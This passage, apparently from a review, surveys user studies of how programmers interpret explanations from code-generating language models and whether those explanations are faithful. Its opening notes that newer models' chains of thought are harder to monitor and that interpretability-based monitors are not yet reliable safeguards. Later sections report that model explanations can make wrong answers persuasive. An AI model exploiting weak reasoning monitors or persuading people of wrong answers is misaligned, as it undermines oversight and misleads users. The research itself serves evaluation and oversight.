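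Written reasoning may become less useful as a substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has made progress on translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

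## What programmers ask of explanations and how they use them

Programmers without access to a model's internal activity can see only the prompt, the code, and any text or highlighting the tool provides. How faithful an explanation they need depends on what they want to know and how they will use the answer.

### Eleven kinds of question

In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) asked 43 employees of a large technology company what they would want to know about a code generator. The paper calls them all software engineers, though only 17 had that job title. Most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects.

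The researchers held nine online workshops of about an hour each. Three were about translating code between programming languages, three about completing code, and three about turning a description into code. Participants imagined they were Alex, an engineer whose team had just received an AI tool. They looked at real output from models of the time, including a translation with a subtle bug, and wrote down the questions Alex would ask.

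The table lists the eleven kinds of question from most to least frequent. The last column applies the distinction between behaviour and computation, which Sun and colleagues did not use.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How specific must a request be? | Fidelity to behaviour |
| Output | Will translated code read like normal Python? | Fidelity to behaviour |
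| Overall working | How exactly does the model generate code? | Fidelity to computation |
| Performance | How often is the code correct? | Test results |
| Improving the output | How can I get more efficient code? | Fidelity to behaviour |
| Control | Can I choose which packages it uses? | Documentation of the tool |
| Why or why not | Why didn't my input work? | Fidelity to behaviour or computation |
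| Training data | Where did the training code come from? | Training records |
| System requirements and impact | Can I use it in a closed-source project? | Documentation of the tool |
| Limitations | Which situations does it not cover? | Test results |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? | Fidelity to behaviour |

Questions about input made up about 16 percent of the total. Attention weights and chains of thought are supposed to answer questions about why the model produced a particular piece of code, but such questions ranked only seventh. Most of the other questions were about what the model does in general, and a programmer could answer many of them by trying it out.

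The order may not hold for programmers today. Sun and colleagues used imaginary scenarios because most engineers had no experience with such tools, and someone who uses one every day has less reason to ask what input it accepts. Participants usually asked "why" when an output was surprising or suspicious, and each workshop gave them only one programming task, which limited their occasions to ask it.

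Explanations also ranked below some other concerns in a more recent workshop, described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026). Participants wrote 64 notes about the difficulties of reviewing code from language models. Thirteen were about broken code, eight about code that didn't match the programmer's intent, and five about a lack of transparency or explainability.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which developers spent longer on complex code when it was labeled as written by a language model, though they read it no more thoroughly. Many of them also valued seeing the prompt. A prompt is an accurate record of one cause of the code, and showing it doesn't require interpreting the network, but it doesn't show which of its words influenced the code.

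### An attention display for rewriting prompts

Sun and colleagues also showed participants rough designs for four features:

- documentation about the model
- a wavy underline beneath lines the model was uncertain about
- a display of attention weights
- information about how teammates used the tool

Participants most often asked for examples and tutorials in the documentation. They wanted the underline marking uncertainty to come with a reason for it and alternative versions of the line. They also wanted to learn from teammates about similar tasks, common errors and how others had tested the tool.

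In the attention display, a user selects part of the generated code and the tool highlights earlier tokens, with stronger colours for larger weights. Participants expected this to help them understand the model and improve their prompts. One said that after seeing a problem, a user could "go back and try tweaking this part of the input". Others wanted to select whole lines or asked for an explanation in words as well as colours.

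To be used in this way, the display must be faithful to the model's behaviour. In one mock-up, a function that was supposed to count prime numbers only reported whether a single number was prime. To fix this by changing the prompt, an engineer would need to know which words had led to the mistake. If the display highlighted the wrong words, the engineer would rewrite them without fixing the function.

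Nobody in the workshops used the display to rewrite a prompt, so the participants were only predicting that it would be useful. The experiments on attention weights give some reason to doubt that prediction, and the students who compared highlighting methods for Kou and colleagues rated raw attention lowest.

### Explanations in programming terms

In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) presented explanations of real predictions. Their method, CodeQ, looks for a small set of tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. It starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the prediction. It then groups the chosen tokens into categories that programmers use, such as loops, conditionals and punctuation. The researchers first trained their model on text with random gaps,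 because an ordinary model may react strangely when most of the prompt is missing.

Their user study had 37 participants, 15 of them researchers and 22 students. The examples were five Python completions and five Java tests from two small models, and eight of the ten contained errors. Participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for selected outputs, and then saw CodeQ's explanations. Khati and colleagues measured the overlap between a participant's tokens A and the method's tokens B as

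|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has seven tokens and they share one, the overlap is 1/13, or about 0.08. The measured overlap was 0.074 for the Python completions and 0.306 for the Java tests.

When participants saw the explanations, however, 53.6 percent agreed with those for the completions and 62 percent with those for the tests. Many people accepted explanations quite unlike their own. They may have learned something from the explanations or had no good grounds for rejecting them, and agreement ratings don't show which.

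Among participants, 89 percent thought CodeQ would be useful for fine-tuning a model, and 56 percent for debugging one. The explanations of completions struck 78 percent as informative, but only 52 percent found the diagrams easy to read.

Eighty-one percent of participants considered CodeQ useful for inferring causal relationships between input and output. This is the result most closely related to fidelity, but participants never changed an input to check whether a relationship they had inferred was real. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare CodeQ with another kind of explanation or test it in a programming task.

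### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, checked readers' beliefs against what the model did. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems, with no programming involved. For a chosen target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

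Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question presented four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the only one that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing.

Participants were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 percent, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, but that sentence was correct for only 40 percent of those questions. Accuracy was 37.8 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning and 20.9 percent, worse than guessing, for Qwen's.

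One problem, in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, helps explain the low scores. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of writing the target sentence.

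The restatement may have counted as unimportant only because the prompt still contained the same number, so deleting the restatement removed no information. Deleting the remark about going step by step changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed how it solved the problem. The experiment measured effects on one later sentence, not on the final answer. It therefore shows that readers are bad at predicting the effects of deletions, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

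Even so, someone debugging a model's reasoning often needs to know which step to change, and these readers mostly couldn't tell. The 21 students who rated reasoning steps for Xue and colleagues took no comparable test, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have done better.

### Fixing and reviewing code

Explanations of code may be useful without being at all faithful to the model, as long as they are right about the code. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with Python's error messages, which beginners often find hard to understand. Each of 103 participants had up to three attempts to fix one short faulty program. They saw Python's own message, a concise rewrite with a hint, or a longer rewrite that explained the likely cause. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote both rewrites.

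Participants preferred the rewrites, especially the concise ones, which they found clearer and less demanding. The rewrites' effect on repairs is uncertain. The combined success rate for beginners and experts was 60 percent with Python's message, 71 percent with the concise rewrite and 73 percent with the longer one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Moraru and colleagues conclude that people can like an explanation better without becoming better at debugging. That is true in general, but their experiment doesn't show that the rewrites failed to help. With only about 35 people per group, it could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 350 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent.

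In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) directly studied how well programmers detect errors. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program if it is false. The researchers took assertions that language models had written for 26 HumanEval functions and asked 86 Python programmers whether each one correctly described its function.

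Kaufman and colleagues give an example based on the function that CodeGen got wrong, which checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion requires that whenever the function returns True, some pair of numbers in the list is that close. It skips pairs with equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself, but this also excludes two separate numbers with the same value. For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return True, but the assertion would reject that result. In the experiment, only 17.6 percent of participants recognised the incorrect assertion for this function.

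Overall, they recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions and 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They spent 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one.

Most of the assertions came with a comment describing them in ordinary language. Each comment matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both. Kaufman and colleagues had expected comments to help, but even exact ones brought no significant improvement. Comments that left out a condition seemed to do harm. With them, participants were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent without a comment, and they were more confident.

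The evidence that incomplete comments lower accuracy is modest. Accuracy was significantly lower only when compared with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The evidence that incomplete comments raise confidence, compared with no comment, is clearer (p = 0.005). A programmer who reads an incomplete comment may think the assertion has been dealt with and stop looking for the missing condition.

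In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python code, with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was a bare recommendation, a recommendation with reasons, or a recommendation with reasons and explanations attached to particular lines.

Participants said they trusted the most detailed version most, but they followed its advice in 77 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent when they saw the reasons alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives reviewers more to disagree with. One participant accepted a change that the model had recommended rejecting, because the recommendation seemed to contradict the model's argument.

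The difference between 77 and 89 percent was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because of a programming mistake, some combinations of code changes and explanations also appeared more often than others, so the changes themselves may have affected the results.

The main limitation is that every recommendation matched the project maintainers' decision. Following the advice was always right by the study's standard, so the experiment couldn't measure whether explanations help reviewers catch bad advice. Closer scrutiny would have looked like a disadvantage here even if it would protect reviewers in practice.

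The table separates what participants achieved from what they thought of the explanations:

| Study | Success at the task | Average time | Trust or confidence, out of 5 | Ratings of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moraru and colleagues | 60% with Python's message, 71% with a concise rewrite, 73% with a longer one | 416, 325 and 424 seconds for successful repairs | Not measured | Rewrites clearer and less demanding, especially concise ones |
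| Kaufman and colleagues | 63% without a comment, 54% with an incomplete one | 94 seconds without a comment, 105 to 115 with one | 3.99 without a comment, 4.25 with an incomplete one | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Followed correct advice 67% of the time without reasons, 89% with reasons, 77% with reasons and details | 164, 148 and 166 seconds | 3.41, 3.77 and 3.99 | Liked using the most detailed version best |

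Explanations didn't reliably save time. Comments on assertions made participants slower, and the other two experiments found no significant difference in time. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) tested a language model's general help with debugging rather than its explanations. It reports that programmers without the model solved more tasks correctly, although novices did better with it.

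### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The clearest evidence that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing comes from outside programming. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Reading a model's argument for or against an answer shifted their ratings, and the arguments could make implausible answers seem more plausible, even though people could have relied on their own judgement for such everyday topics.

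Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness", according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Danry and colleagues found that deliberately misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can still be a faithful report of the mistake, so these experiments measure persuasion and not fidelity.

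People may also accept wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with 78.2 percent of a model's wrong answers and 67.2 percent of its right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. To show that an explanation made a wrong answer more convincing, researchers need a comparison group that saw the same answer without the explanation.

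Readers' preferences don't reliably identify good explanations either. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate chains of thought for medical calculations. The ratings were more closely related to how often a chain led different models to the same answer than to how often that answer was right. The study compared just four ways of producing the chains, so this result is only suggestive. But the models often agreed on a wrong answer when given the same chain, so an explanation can be easy to follow and still lead every reader to the same mistake.

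### Varying fidelity without changing plausibility

User studies can show whether an explanation helps people, persuades them or makes them rely more on a model. Their results alone don't establish whether the explanation is faithful, because participants would react to the same words in the same way even if the network had worked differently. To find out whether faithfulness matters to programmers, researchers would have to give them explanations that are equally convincing but differ in how accurately they describe the model.

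The random-number function that Karvonen and colleagues investigated would make a good test case. Gemma usually misstated the function's range, but almost never did so when the parameters had names other than `max` and `min`. One group of programmers could read that Gemma had relied on the names, a second could read that the rounding had confused it, and a third would get no explanation. Other people would first have to rate the two explanations as equally convincing. The explanations would also have to say the same things about the code, so that neither helped participants understand the function more than the other did.

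Participants would then do three things:

- decide whether Gemma's answer was correct
- predict its answers for similar functions with different names or a different way of rounding
- edit the prompt to prevent the mistake

If the need for faithfulness depends on what an explanation is used for, the faithful explanation should improve people's predictions and edits, but not their judgements about whether the answer was correct. Researchers should also record how confident people are, since an unfaithful explanation would do more harm if people were just as sure of the wrong predictions it led to.

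Kaufman and colleagues came close to this design by varying the accuracy of comments. But their comments described an assertion, not what had led a model to write it, and the researchers didn't check that the versions were equally convincing. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that would combine their three levels of explanation with both good and bad advice. That study would show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, but not whether faithful explanations help more than unfaithful ones.

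Mayne and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as the readers. The readers' predictions became only slightly worse when the explanation came from a different model. The questions weren't about programming, and the replacement explanations may have been nearly as faithful as the originals. If the effect on programmers is also small, an experiment with 34 or even 103 participants would probably be too small to detect it.
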